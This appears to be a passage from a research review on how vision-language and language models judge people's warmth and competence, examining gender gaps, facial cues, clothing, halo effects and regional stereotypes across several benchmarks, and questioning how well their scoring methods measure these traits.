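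### The scores and the words disagree

Choi and colleagues also listed the words that were typical of pictures of women or men and close in meaning to warmth or competence, but these lists don't fit the scores well.

| | Typical of women | Typical of men |
|---|---|---|
| Competence-related words | graceful, elegant, beauty | distinguished, responsibility, intellectual |
| Warmth-related words | confident, strong, beauty | lively, welcoming, good |

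Choi and colleagues read the first row as support for their finding that women score higher. But a reader who saw only that row would probably say that the models describe men as more competent, because "intellectual" is about ability and "beauty" is about looks. The second row fits the finding better, since "welcoming" is a warm word.

These are only examples, and a few striking words can differ from the average of thousands of descriptions. "Confident" is one of the six words that define competence in BASIC, yet it appears among the warmth-related words, which had to have a similarity to the warmth axis of at least 0.5 in absolute value. "Beauty" met that threshold for both axes, so the two may overlap considerably.

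If they do, BASIC's formula could produce the reversed warmth gap by lowering the warmth scores of descriptions that are also close to the competence words. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

The colour results offer some indirect support. In all eight models, people in blue pictures scored higher on warmth and lower on competence than people in red ones. A formula that sets the two dimensions against each other would tend to produce opposite differences like these for any attribute. But in both Pixtral models, people in red pictures scored lower than people in white ones on both dimensions, so real differences between descriptions can outweigh the formula's effect.

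All eight models described women in more positive language, which matches VL-Gender's finding that assistants tend to give women the favourable words. Yet in six of the models, the descriptions of women were supposedly less warm.

That combination is possible because sentiment accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in BASIC's warmth scores (0.189² ≈ 0.036) and almost none of the variation in its competence scores. Comparing these scores with human ratings of the same descriptions would help to show what they measure.

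### Two people in one picture

In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the assistant choose between people. Their benchmark contains more than 30 million images, each showing two generated pictures side by side. It covers 167 identities, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "plumber", and 75 activities.

The trait questions use portraits that show no activity, and the assistant answers questions such as "Who among the two in this image is honest?" The 30 pairs of opposites cover sociability (7), morality (5), ability (5), agency (5), status (6) and politics (2). Agency here includes words such as "confident", "ambitious" and "dominant", so it is close to assertiveness. The design therefore separates the facets that BASIC and the competence ratings combine.

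Each pair of opposites gives a polarity score, based on how often the assistant chose an identity for the high word and for the low one.

VIGNETTE could have been the best of the three tests for gender, but its published text and tables don't compare trait scores for women and men. Raj and colleagues concentrate on nationality, religion, appearance and occupation, and provide the detailed results in their online data.

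Those data would be limited evidence about gender anyway. Only two of the 167 identities, "woman" and "man", are about gender. The collection has about 330 portraits for 329 combinations of identity and sex, which suggests one portrait for each. If so, the trait comparison uses one picture of a woman and one of a man, and any gap could come from those two faces rather than from gender.

For the activities, the benchmark has 75 pictures of a woman and a man doing the same thing. Human annotators judged the two people visually distinguishable in only 53 of them. If an assistant guessed in the other 22, a true gap of 20 percentage points would show up as about 14.

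The most direct gender example in the study by Raj and colleagues is a single picture of a man and a woman cooking. When they asked an assistant whom to hire as a chef, its attention was stronger on the man's face and body. One picture can't establish a pattern, and although attention shows which parts of a picture the model weighted, it doesn't prove that those parts determined the answer.

A later version of the study adds small tests of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 models. These tests cover only choices for roles, not traits. One set of tables lists women and men in separate rows but apparently pairs people within each sex, so the difference between the rows does not measure a gender gap.

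### When trait scores and choices disagree

Raj and colleagues also asked the three models they had tested on traits (LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and DeepSeek-VL2) whom the user should choose for a role, such as a cook, when both people in the picture were doing the relevant activity. The models' choices often did not follow their trait judgments.

- The models attached many unfavourable traits to Black, Moroccan and Nepali people but frequently chose them for roles.
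- They saw German and Greek people as capable but seldom chose them.
- They gave "handsome" and "attractive" people low competence scores but chose them more often than others.

Some groups did get consistent treatment, such as old people and people with glasses, who did badly throughout. Raj and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer an assistant's choices directly from its trait judgments. They don't report an overall correlation between the two, so it is unclear how common the mismatches are. The pictures may explain some mismatches, since the trait questions used plain portraits and the role questions showed people at work.

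Howard and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch for gender. LLaVA-1.5-7B rated women higher than men on both warmth and competence for all five physical types. But when the researchers asked what salary it would offer the people in the same pictures, it offered women less for all five types, averaging about $62,600 for women and $66,200 for men. BakLLaVA and LLaVA-Gemma also offered women less on average, while LLaVA-1.5-13B offered them more. InstructBLIP gave no usable salaries.

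One possible reason is that the questions draw on different things the model has learned. A salary question may bring up what the training text says women and men earn, whereas a rating question may bring up polite evaluations of people. An assistant also doesn't need to follow the BIAS map's path from judgments through emotions to actions, so an auditor who wants to know whether it would discriminate in hiring or pay has to ask about those decisions directly.

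### One model, opposite answers

The studies agree most on competence in open answers. GPT-4o used more competence words for women in keyword lists, seven of BASIC's eight models described women in words that scored significantly higher on competence, and VL-Gender's models attributed more skills to women. The studies used different pictures, models and scoring methods, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing. However, the competence words in BASIC include compliments on appearance.

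They clash on warmth, and differences between models can't fully explain this because InstructBLIP-7B appears in two of the studies.

| How the researchers measured it | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 (Howard and colleagues) | Women higher in all 11 comparisons | Men higher in 10 of 11 |
| Dictionary words in keywords (Howard and colleagues) | No counts reported | Depends on physical type |
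| Similarity scores for free descriptions (Choi and colleagues) | Men higher | Women higher |

The 11 comparisons are the five physical types and the six ethnic groups. InstructBLIP gave the traditional human pattern when the researchers asked for a number, but the reverse when they asked for a description and scored the text with BASIC's formula.

The wording of the questions could explain much of the difference in the competence results. The rating question included assertiveness, which people attribute more to men, while BASIC's words are mostly about ability, which people now attribute slightly more to women.

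No such difference in wording explains the warmth results, because both studies used words such as "warm" and "friendly". The cause could be the pictures, the prompt or the scoring. The pictures seem the least likely, since both studies used generated pictures of people at work. The prompt may matter more, because a request for an objective description invites remarks about clothes and posture, and the warmth score then depends on incidental words. The scoring formula is also a strong candidate, for the reasons given above.

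Existing data could distinguish between these explanations. Howard and colleagues have published the answers they collected, including InstructBLIP's detailed descriptions of the same pictures it gave ratings for. If BASIC's formula scored the men in those descriptions as warmer but human readers rated the women as warmer, the formula would be at fault. If the readers also rated the men as warmer, the mismatch between InstructBLIP's descriptions and its ratings would be real.

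## Do these models organise their judgments of people as humans do?

An auditor who scores an assistant on warmth and competence assumes that a theory of how people judge others also fits the model. InstructBLIP's contradictory results on warmth give reason to check this assumption. A model could place groups where people place them, with nurses high on warmth and bankers low. Its answers about dozens of traits could also reduce to the same two dimensions, warmth and competence. Or its scores could have the same causes as people's judgments, so that status raises a group's competence score and competition lowers its warmth score.

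A model can match people in one of these ways and not in the others. If BASIC's scores are right, most of its models roughly reverse the positions people usually give women and men, but they might still judge people on the same dimensions as humans do. A model that had memorised the results of the 2002 surveys would reproduce every position and the correlation with status, even if status played no part in its answers.

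An auditor can report a difference in position as a finding. A difference in dimensions is more serious, because averaging "honest" and "friendly" into a warmth score makes sense only if the two tend to rise and fall together in the model's answers. The causes matter for predicting how a model will treat an untested group.

### Which face looks more competent?

For single traits, assistants mostly pick the same faces as people. Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, showed ChatGPT pairs of faces that people had rated high and low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. ChatGPT's choice agreed with the human ratings for most pairs. The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, which shows people with neutral expressions (PsyPost, *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*), so broad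 smiles can't explain the agreement. The test was easy, though, because each pair set a high-rated face against a low-rated one.

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, used a finer scale in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 choices. Their faces came from earlier research in which psychologists used human ratings to work out which features of shape and skin made a face look competent or trustworthy, then exaggerated or reduced those features by computer. Versions of the same face therefore differed by a known amount, measured in standard deviations (SD). Lehr and colleagues showed a model two versions and asked which person was more competent, or more incompetent. They also swapped the order of the faces.

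The table shows how often each model chose the face that people would be expected to choose. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model and trait | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trustworthiness | 72.7% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o, competence | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, competence | 89.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 78.5% |
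| GPT-5, competence | 94.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, competence | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o also extended the judgments to related words. It tended to choose the more competent-looking face as more confident, smart and hardworking, and the more trustworthy-looking face as warmer and more sincere. It did so about 74 per cent of the time for each set of words. Its choices matched people's more often when the word was favourable (80 per cent) than when it was unfavourable (72 per cent).

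GPT-4o probably had not memorised ratings of these faces. When Lehr and colleagues asked it where the pictures came from, it identified them as computer-generated but never named the source. It also judged the trustworthiness of rhesus macaques from photographs, and in 66 per cent of 150 choices it picked the monkey that people had rated as nicer. There were only ten monkeys, so this is weaker evidence than the results for human faces.

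The models' judgments carried over into their advice. When the researchers asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund or who should manage a retirement portfolio, GPT-4o recommended the more competent-looking face 75 per cent of the time. The three newer models did so more often, with Gemini at 87 per cent, Claude at 89 per cent and GPT-5 at 97 per cent.

### More consistent than people

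The models agree with people on direction, but GPT-4o chose the expected face in the competence task more often than people were estimated to. Lehr and colleagues based this estimate on people's ratings of the same faces on a nine-point scale. They estimated that people would choose the expected face about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o. For the most different pairs, the figures were 64 per cent for people and 98 per cent for GPT-4o.

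Lehr and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate some of the faces on the nine-point scale, 50 times each. The amount of computer alteration explained 81 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but less than 4 per cent of the variation in people's. The researchers say this may mean GPT-4o amplifies the human bias. But human raters disagree with one another, whereas GPT-4o's ratings all came from one model, so part of the difference may be due to more consistent ratings and not a stronger bias. The researchers leave that question open.

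People often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, while GPT-4o consistently rated the most extreme faces as the most competent. The newer models were sometimes closer to people. Claude, for example, chose the expected face slightly less often at 6 SD than at 4 SD.

The experiments give a reason to expect a gender gap, although they didn't compare women's faces with men's. People see the competent-looking faces in this collection as more masculine, so an assistant that picks those faces could favour men even if no question mentions gender. It is less clear whether this would also help a masculine-looking woman, since human raters reward masculinity in women's faces only up to a point.

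### What older models learned first

CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, shows how a model may acquire such impressions. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied 43 versions of it in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. They compared people's ratings of 1,004 generated faces on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness, with CLIP's scores for phrases such as "a photo of someone who is trustworthy".

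The more people agreed with one another about an attribute, the more closely CLIP's scores followed theirs, with a correlation between .72 and .76 in all three families of models. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that a model is more likely to learn an impression if the people who produced its training data share it.

Part of this relation may come from noise in the human ratings. When raters disagree about who looks trustworthy, their average is noisier, which limits how strongly any model can correlate with it. At least 30 people rated each face, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

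Comparing models trained on different amounts of data gives separate evidence. The table shows average correlations between CLIP and human ratings for models trained on three collections of captioned pictures.

| Attribute | 80 million pictures | 400 million pictures | 2.3 billion pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | .76 | .86 | .88 |
| Smart | .25 | .45 | .42 |
| Trustworthy | −.06 | .04 | .36 |
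| Dominant | .00 | .06 | .11 |

In Wolfe and colleagues' study, even models trained on the smallest dataset reproduced human judgments of happiness, which is visible in a face. Only those trained on the largest dataset did so for trustworthiness, which can't be seen directly. Noise in the human ratings can't explain why trustworthiness emerged with more data, because the same ratings were used throughout. The models barely reproduced human judgments of dominance, although it is one of the two main dimensions in the best-known model of how people judge faces.

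### Does one good-or-bad impression swallow both dimensions?

A model's ratings of how trustworthy and how competent faces look can match people's ratings without the model distinguishing the two traits. If it rated faces only on how favourable they looked overall, it would give the same faces high scores on both. Component analysis, which psychologists used to find the dimensions of face impressions, can detect this.

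Suppose an assistant rates many portraits on warmth and competence, and an auditor rescales the ratings so that both have the same spread. The analysis looks for the combination of the two ratings that varies most from one portrait to the next. If their correlation is *r*, then

share of variation in the largest component = (1 + |*r*|) ÷ 2

The sign of *r* determines what that component means.

| Correlation *r* | Largest component | Its share |
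|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | Warmth plus competence, or overall favourability | 90% |
| 0 | None stands out | 50% |
| −0.5 | Warmth minus competence, or mixed stereotypes | 75% |

In the top row, an auditor who reports two scores is mostly reporting one score twice.

In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate 468 stills and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films. The ratings covered 136 usable features, including personality traits, feelings and actions such as eating. Ten people rated each feature of each picture. For stills, the model's ratings correlated with the human average at .74, on average across features. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at only .59.

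The researchers then correlated each feature with every other, once for the model and once for people. The two sets of correlations matched closely (.89 for stills and .87 for clips). In a component analysis, the human ratings had eight meaningful components, and the model's leading components resembled them, especially the first five.

The largest of those components ran from unpleasant to pleasant and the next from empathetic to dominant. These aren't warmth and competence, and are closer to the valence and dominance that psychologists find in face impressions. A feminine–masculine component came eighth. The material may explain some of this, because a film scene, unlike a portrait of a stranger, shows actors quarrelling, kissing or crying.

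An overall good-or-bad impression could also be influencing the model's ratings despite the match of .89. Suppose three pairs of traits have correlations of .20, .40 and −.10 in people, and .30, .60 and −.15 in a model. Each correlation is 1.5 times as strong in the model, yet the two sets match perfectly, because multiplying every value in one set by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation between the sets. This is a real possibility in the data from Santavirta and colleagues because GPT-4.1 rated all the features of a picture in one answer, so an early rating could affect later ones, whereas each person rated only six to eight features.

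Studies of attractiveness give more direct evidence. People tend to credit good-looking strangers with other good qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Kramer found the same effect in ChatGPT, which judged more attractive faces to be more confident, intelligent and sociable. These traits belong to separate facets (assertiveness, ability and sociability), so a single feature of the face raised scores for both warmth and competence. Yonemitsu and Imano (2026), in *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect*, report a similar result for intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability.

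People show halo effects too, so finding one in a model doesn't mean that the model differs from people. But a halo can make gender gaps harder to interpret. If the women in a set of photographs are more attractive than the men, the model could show a gender gap on every favourable trait, and an auditor might mistake this for two separate stereotypes.

Lehr and colleagues asked about competence only with the competence faces and about trustworthiness only with the trustworthiness faces, so their experiments don't show how far the models separate the two dimensions. A crossed test would also ask about trustworthiness with the competence faces. If a model chose the competent-looking face as more trustworthy almost every time, it would be using one general impression for both questions.

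CLIP's associations suggest some merging of warmth and competence. In the version that Wolfe and colleagues examined most closely, faces that scored as trustworthy also tended to score as smart and happy, whereas in people's ratings trustworthiness went with cuteness. The model and the human raters grouped the attributes in broadly similar ways, and differed mainly in these links between particular attributes.

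### Separating favourability from stereotype

An auditor who has both gender gaps can check how much of the result is general favourability:

favourability gap = (warmth gap + competence gap) ÷ 2

contrast gap = warmth gap − competence gap

The contrast gap is positive when a model leans towards women more on warmth than on competence, as in the traditional stereotype. Here are both measures for four of the models Howard and colleagues tested, calculated from the average gaps in the models' ratings.

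| Model | Warmth gap | Competence gap | Favourability gap | Contrast gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | +0.42 | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| InstructBLIP | +0.12 | −0.11 | about 0 | +0.23 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.17 | −0.04 |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5-13B have nearly the same warmth gap, but it is part of a different pattern in each. InstructBLIP's ratings show a mixed stereotype and favour neither gender overall. LLaVA-1.5-13B's ratings favour women about equally on warmth and competence, so a single favourability score would capture nearly all of the gender difference.

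The subtraction works only if the two scales are comparable. If a model used a wider range of numbers for warmth than for competence, the same general preference would produce a larger warmth gap and look like a stereotype. The auditor should therefore divide each gap by the spread of ratings on that scale before subtracting.

### Language models and named groups

Several studies have tested more thoroughly whether language models given only text organise their judgments of people as humans do. These studies show what a model has learned about groups, which an assistant may draw on once it has categorised a person in a picture, but they can't show how an assistant reacts to a face.

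Wu, Li and Xue, in *SCoUT*, recovered the positions of 98 groups by comparison. They named two groups, asked a model which was warmer or more competent, and repeated the question in both orders. Then they looked for the set of positions that best explained all the choices, using a formula that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927:

chance of choosing group A over group B = Φ((*u*A − *u*B) ÷ √(*s*A² + *s*B²))

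Here *u* is a group's position and *s* is how much the model's judgment of that group varies. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose nurses are at 1.5 on warmth and lawyers at 0.5, with *s* equal to 0.5 for both. Then 1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.41, and Φ(1.41) is 0.92, so the model should choose nurses in about 92 of 100 comparisons. If the positions were only 0.1 apart, it should choose nurses in about 56.

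The researchers tested the positions by using them to predict choices left out of the calculation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the predictions were right about 95 per cent of the time on competence and 96 per cent on warmth. For DeepSeek-7B, the figures were 75 and 69 per cent, rising to 88 and 84 when the prompt asked for reasoning first. These percentages measure how consistent a model's choices are with each other, so a model with a consistent ranking very unlike a human one would score just as well.

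With the reasoning prompt, the models also largely agreed with one another, with an average rank correlation of .92 for warmth and .97 for competence. When a model rated groups one at a time, more than a third received exactly the same warmth score. Comparisons separated groups that had tied in these ratings.

Wu and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, the many small components that carry information from one word to another. They tested whether a head's activity, when the model read a group's name, could predict that group's position. The best heads gave rank correlations of .83 for warmth and .90 for competence. Changing the activity of such heads also shifted the model's text in the intended direction. However, the researchers asked about warmth and competence from the start, so the result can't show that the model would organise groups this way unprompted.

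*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It applies component analysis to a language model's internal representations of 385 traits, each a list of 3,584 numbers. The largest component accounts for 37 per cent of the variation and arranges traits by intellectual refinement and competence. The next accounts for 22 per cent and arranges them by warmth. These components resemble the intellectual and social axes that psychologists derived in 1968 from human judgments of trait words.

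This is good evidence that a model can recover something like the human dimensions from language, but it isn't a clean confirmation. First, the warmth component also separates pleasant traits from unpleasant ones, so it mixes warmth with valence, as VL-Gender's adjectives do. Second, the analysis concerns how the model represents trait words. A model could represent "honest" and "friendly" as similar and still respond to different features of a portrait when deciding which applies.

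### More than two dimensions

Language models' free descriptions of groups go well beyond warmth and competence. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan extended their work on ChatGPT's 50-word descriptions of social categories to two more models. They sorted the answers into the roughly 14 dimensions found in people's free descriptions and compared the average for each dimension with the human average.

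| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that all the dimensions cover | 93.5% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Answers that warmth and competence cover | about 54% | about 54% | 63% |
| Correlation with people: how often each dimension comes up | .94 | .96 | .94 |
| Correlation with people: whether answers are high or low on it | .56 | .60 | .60 |
| Correlation with people: how favourable the answers are | .23 | .27 | .11 |

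The models describe groups along the same dimensions as people do, in much the same proportions. Warmth and competence come up most, followed by dimensions such as status, beliefs, appearance and emotions. An audit limited to warmth and competence would miss more than a third of what these models associate with a group. The models match people much less closely on whether a group is described as high or low on each dimension, and the correlations for this are imprecise because they rest on only eight dimensions.

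Much of the disagreement between the models and humans is in tone. ChatGPT and Mixtral gave favourable answers on average, whereas human stereotypes tend to be negative. Llama 3 was neutral. It was the only one of the three that Nicolas and Caliskan tested as a base model, before the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They suggest that this training, which discourages offensive answers, makes the stereotypes more positive. If so, a chatbot's generally favourable answers come partly from its developers' training and are weak evidence of the stereotypes in the text it learned from.

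Warmth and competence are also too coarse to show which of their facets differ by gender. ChatGPT used more warmth words for women, including more words about sociability, while its answers about men concerned assertiveness more often. VL-Gender's models didn't show this division when they judged people in photographs, although those were different models answering closed questions.

Sociability accounted for 7.8 per cent of ChatGPT's first answers and 17.5 per cent of its fiftieth answers. People also tend to mention ability early and warmth later. An auditor who asks for five keywords may therefore get proportionately fewer words about sociability than one who asks for a longer description.

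### Mixed stereotypes of Chinese regions

In the photograph studies, attractive faces got higher scores on both dimensions. Language models can show the opposite pattern when they rate named groups. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate people from China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models rated four warmth traits (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four competence traits (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition).

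In all six models, regions with higher warmth scores tended to have lower competence scores. The rank correlations ranged from −.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −.16 in GPT-5.4, and all except GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. A contrast between warmth and competence would, by the formula for two ratings, account for 78 per cent of the variation in Gemini's rankings and 58 per cent in GPT-5.4's. Models that lean towards mixed stereotypes can therefore differ greatly in how much of their judgment those stereotypes explain.

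The models' ratings of the regions agreed well on competence (an average correlation of .88 between models) and somewhat less on warmth (.76). The models differed in how far apart they rated the regions, with GLM-5.2 spreading its ratings about one and a half times as widely as Claude Sonnet 5.

These negative correlations are the best evidence here against a single good-or-bad factor, but they come from text. A region's name may call up wealth, industry and old jokes about the locals, while a plain portrait shows little except looks. The same assistant could plausibly give mixed stereotypes for named groups and show a halo effect for faces. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether any one assistant does both.

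### Status and competition

The stereotype content model is also meant to explain why groups are rated as they are on warmth and competence. The regional study offers the most relevant evidence, because Di and colleagues compared the six models' scores with economic statistics for 31 mainland regions. The table gives the correlations averaged over the six models.

| Regional statistic | Competence | Warmth |
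|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy (GDP) | .81 | −.33 |
| Disposable income per person | .68 | −.31 |
| Number of broadband users | .61 | −.21 |

The competence column fits the theory, since the models rate richer regions as more competent. However, GDP and the number of broadband users are totals, which are larger in regions with more people. Such regions probably also appear more often in the text that models learn from. Income per person is a better stand-in for status, and its correlation with competence is lower, though still strong. The correlations in the 2002 surveys were higher (about .98), but those surveys compared two sets of perceptions from the same raters, whereas Di and colleagues compared model ratings with official figures.

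The models' decisions also favoured residents of richer regions. When two candidates differed only in their region, a region's share of job-related choices correlated at .76 with its GDP.

None of these statistics measures competition, so they don't test the theory's account of warmth. The weak negative correlations with wealth might mean that models treat rich regions as rivals of everyone else, or they might equally reflect a stereotype of cold, busy cities and friendly villages.

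Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. People may resent a group that competes with them for jobs, while a language model, which doesn't compete for jobs, can reproduce that resentment from text people have written. To test whether status itself affects a model's answers, a researcher could describe an invented group, vary only its income or prestige, and check whether the model's competence score for the group changes. Because the group is invented, the model could not repeat an existing stereotype of it.

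None of the face studies by Kramer, Lehr or Wolfe and their colleagues tests the effect of status or competition. BASIC's pictures could provide a rough test of status, because they show people in 102 occupations whose prestige human raters could score. Competition would be harder to show in a picture, but an auditor could present the same portrait twice, describing the person once as a colleague on the user's team and once as a rival for the user's job, and compare the warmth scores.

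## Is the model reacting to gender, or to smiles, clothes and other cues in the picture?

Photographs of women and men differ in more than gender. If the women in a photo set smile more often than the men, an assistant that responds only to smiles will rate the women as warmer. The auditor will then report the effect of smiling as a gender gap.

Suppose an assistant gives every smiling person a warmth score of 0.80 and everyone else 0.50, whatever their gender. In the photo set, 70 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men smile:

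average for women = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71

average for men = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.62

The gap is +0.09, although the assistant treats a smiling woman exactly like a smiling man. It equals the effect of a smile (0.30) times the difference in how often women and men smile (0.30). With several cues, and as long as each cue has the same effect for both genders,

gender gap = effect of apparent gender itself + the sum, over all cues, of (effect of the cue × difference in how often women and men show it)

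Smiles are only one such cue. Attractiveness is another, and Gulati (2025) found that seven open assistants use it when they judge people.

### How much the rest of the picture reveals

Large photo sets contain many differences of this kind. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, took four sets that researchers use to measure gender bias and trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from one aspect of the picture at a time. Random guessing would be right half the time. A classifier given only a list of the objects in the picture was right 71 to 81 per cent of the time. One given the background, with the person blacked out, was right 58 to 66 per cent of the time, and one given a version shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, which keeps little except colour, was right 56 to 68 per cent of the time. Colour may matter to an audit, since BASIC's blue pictures got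 higher warmth scores than its red ones. Lighting revealed almost nothing about gender in three of the four sets.

The researchers then altered the photographs slightly and asked six assistants yes, no or unsure questions like VL-Gender's. Blacking out 10 per cent of the objects changed the gender gap by between 1 and 49 per cent of its original size, depending on the assistant and the photo set. Weakly blurring the background changed it by between 6 and 175 per cent. Even strong changes in brightness never changed it by more than 10 per cent, so the assistants weren't simply reacting to any alteration. The assistants' ranking by bias also changed. On one photo set, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased when the researchers covered some of the objects.

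These percentages can make small changes look dramatic. If a gap goes from 0.006 to −0.004, it has changed by 167 per cent, but few users would notice either gap. Hirota and colleagues left out gaps below 0.005 for this reason, but some of the gaps they kept are still very small. A black patch is also a cruder disturbance than a change in brightness, so part of the difference between their effects may come from the patch itself. The results still show that a gap measured on ordinary photographs depends heavily on things other than the person.

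Cues other than gender are less of a problem in VL-Gender because it used pictures cropped around the person and filtered out those that revealed a job, but the cropped pictures still show the smile, the hair and often the collar.

### What a smile does

One way to separate the cues is to make faces in which each of them varies independently. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used 18,000 synthetic faces built from 100 starting points. Each starting point gave six people, a woman and a man in each of three racial groups, who were otherwise as alike as possible. Each of the six then appeared in 30 versions that differed in age, smile, lighting or pose:

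100 starting points × 6 people × 30 versions = 18,000

The researchers scored the faces with CLIP, using phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". They took the adjectives from the stereotype content model and the ABC model. For each score, they measured how well the phrase matched the face and subtracted the match for the same phrase without the adjective.

Changing the smile moved the scores more than changing the age did, and changing the lighting moved them about as much as changing the age. The largest differences were between individual starting faces of the same gender and race. An auditor using only a few faces of each gender could therefore easily mistake a difference between individuals for one between women and men.

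Smiling affected both warmth and agency. As the faces went from a frown to a smile, their scores rose for high-agency words such as "powerful" and "confident" and fell for low-agency words such as "meek". The two sets of scores had an almost perfect negative correlation (−.99). The corresponding correlation for communion was weaker (−.54) and not statistically significant. A difference in smiling could therefore look like a gap in assertiveness as well as warmth.

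CLIP still distinguished women from men when everything else was the same. It separated them most clearly on high-agency words and on low-communion words such as "dishonest" and "threatening", and Asian men scored highest on both. So smiles can't explain every gender difference in CLIP's scores.

The effect of a smile also depended on the person's race and gender. Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when they frowned and the highest when they smiled broadly. Smiling lowered men's scores on the low-communion words but raised those of Asian and Black women. Hausladen and colleagues did not expect this and suggest testing whether people do the same.

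The researchers also compared the synthetic faces with FairFace and UTKFace, two large sets of real photographs that don't control for smiles, lighting or poses. In the synthetic set, Black women's competence scores fell steeply with age, and their warmth scores fell until middle age and then rose. Neither pattern was visible in the real photographs. The researchers conclude that uncontrolled cues hid both patterns. The patterns could also come from the synthetic faces themselves, for example if the generator ages Black women's faces differently, although human raters found that the changes to the faces worked equally well across groups.

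These results come from one version of CLIP, which is not an assistant. Unlike CLIP, an assistant can decline to answer, respond to how a question is worded, or give the polite answers it was trained to give. CLIP also separates opposites poorly. Hausladen and colleagues found that its representations of favourable and unfavourable words on a dimension were about as close to each other as those of words on the same side. The study is good evidence that smiles can drive trait scores in a vision-language model, but it doesn't show how much they affect an assistant's trait judgments.

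### Clothes, hair and make-up

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested six open assistants in *StylisticBias*. They generated 500 faces and edited each about 50 times, changing one thing at a time, such as the hairstyle, glasses or clothes. This gave about 25,000 pictures, of which they used 15,726. The assistants chose one word from each of 25 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "fraudulent", and the score was the share of answers in which they chose the favourable word.

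The researchers compared groups by calculating the standard deviation of the group averages for each word pair, then averaging across pairs. The result was 0.030 for gender, 0.038 for ethnicity, 0.069 for body type and 0.075 for age. With only two groups, the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so women and men differed by about 0.06 on a typical word pair. For three equally spaced age groups, 0.075 would mean a difference of about 0.18 between the youngest and the oldest. Gender therefore had a small effect, but because the measure has no sign, it can't show whether women scored higher on warmth and men on assertiveness, as people would expect.

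The gender effect is also small partly because of how the researchers made the faces. The original 500 people have neutral expressions, no make-up, no jewellery and hair tucked behind their ears, so many of the usual signs of gender are missing. When the researchers put some of them back, the scores moved by as much as the gender difference itself:

| Change to the picture | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
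| Red lipstick | +0.068 | not tested |
| Heavy make-up | +0.036 | not tested |
| Full beard | not tested | +0.075 |
| Long hair | +0.006 | −0.021 |
| Short hair | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| Bald | +0.017 | +0.006 |
| Multiple piercings | +0.011 | −0.023 |
| Messy hair | −0.069 | −0.053 |

The shifts are averages over all six assistants and all 25 items. About 15 of the 34 changes tested accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the total shift, counting both increases and decreases.

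Long hair lowered men's scores by two percentage points and slightly raised women's. Women also gained a little from short hair or baldness, which doesn't fit a general penalty for breaking gender norms. The penalty may apply only to men, or the assistants may give long-haired men lower scores for some other reason. An effect this small would be hard to notice in use.

Clothes had the largest effects. Worn or distressed clothing lowered scores by about 0.17 for young and middle-aged people, while formal and business clothes raised them by more than 0.11 for both women and men. Part of each shift comes from a change in framing, because the clothing pictures show the whole body and the originals show only the head and shoulders. Comparing two outfits avoids this problem. Business clothes scored 0.070 higher than casual clothes for men and 0.064 higher for women, a smaller effect, but still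 larger than the typical gender difference.

### Are the appearance-sensitive items really competence items?

Changes in appearance affected some items much more than others. Kolli and colleagues conclude that the sensitive items correspond to competence, while warmth items stay comparatively stable. If that were right, an auditor would need to control clothes carefully when measuring competence, but less so when measuring warmth.

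The items don't support this conclusion well. The most sensitive category contains five favourable words: home owner, educated, wealthy, attractive and stylish. Three describe money, property or schooling, and two describe looks. None describes ability or assertiveness, though "educated" comes close. "Competent", "intelligent" and "confident" are in another category with "likeable" and "extraverted", which are closer to warmth.

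"Stylish" and "wealthy" account for almost all of the average shift. The average over all 25 items was +0.0144, which adds up to 0.36. "Stylish" contributed about 0.244 of this and "wealthy" about 0.114, or 0.358 together. The other 23 items add up to almost nothing, though individual items may have moved, since rises and falls cancel out in the total. A change of clothes can be expected to make someone look more stylish, and that is little evidence about competence.

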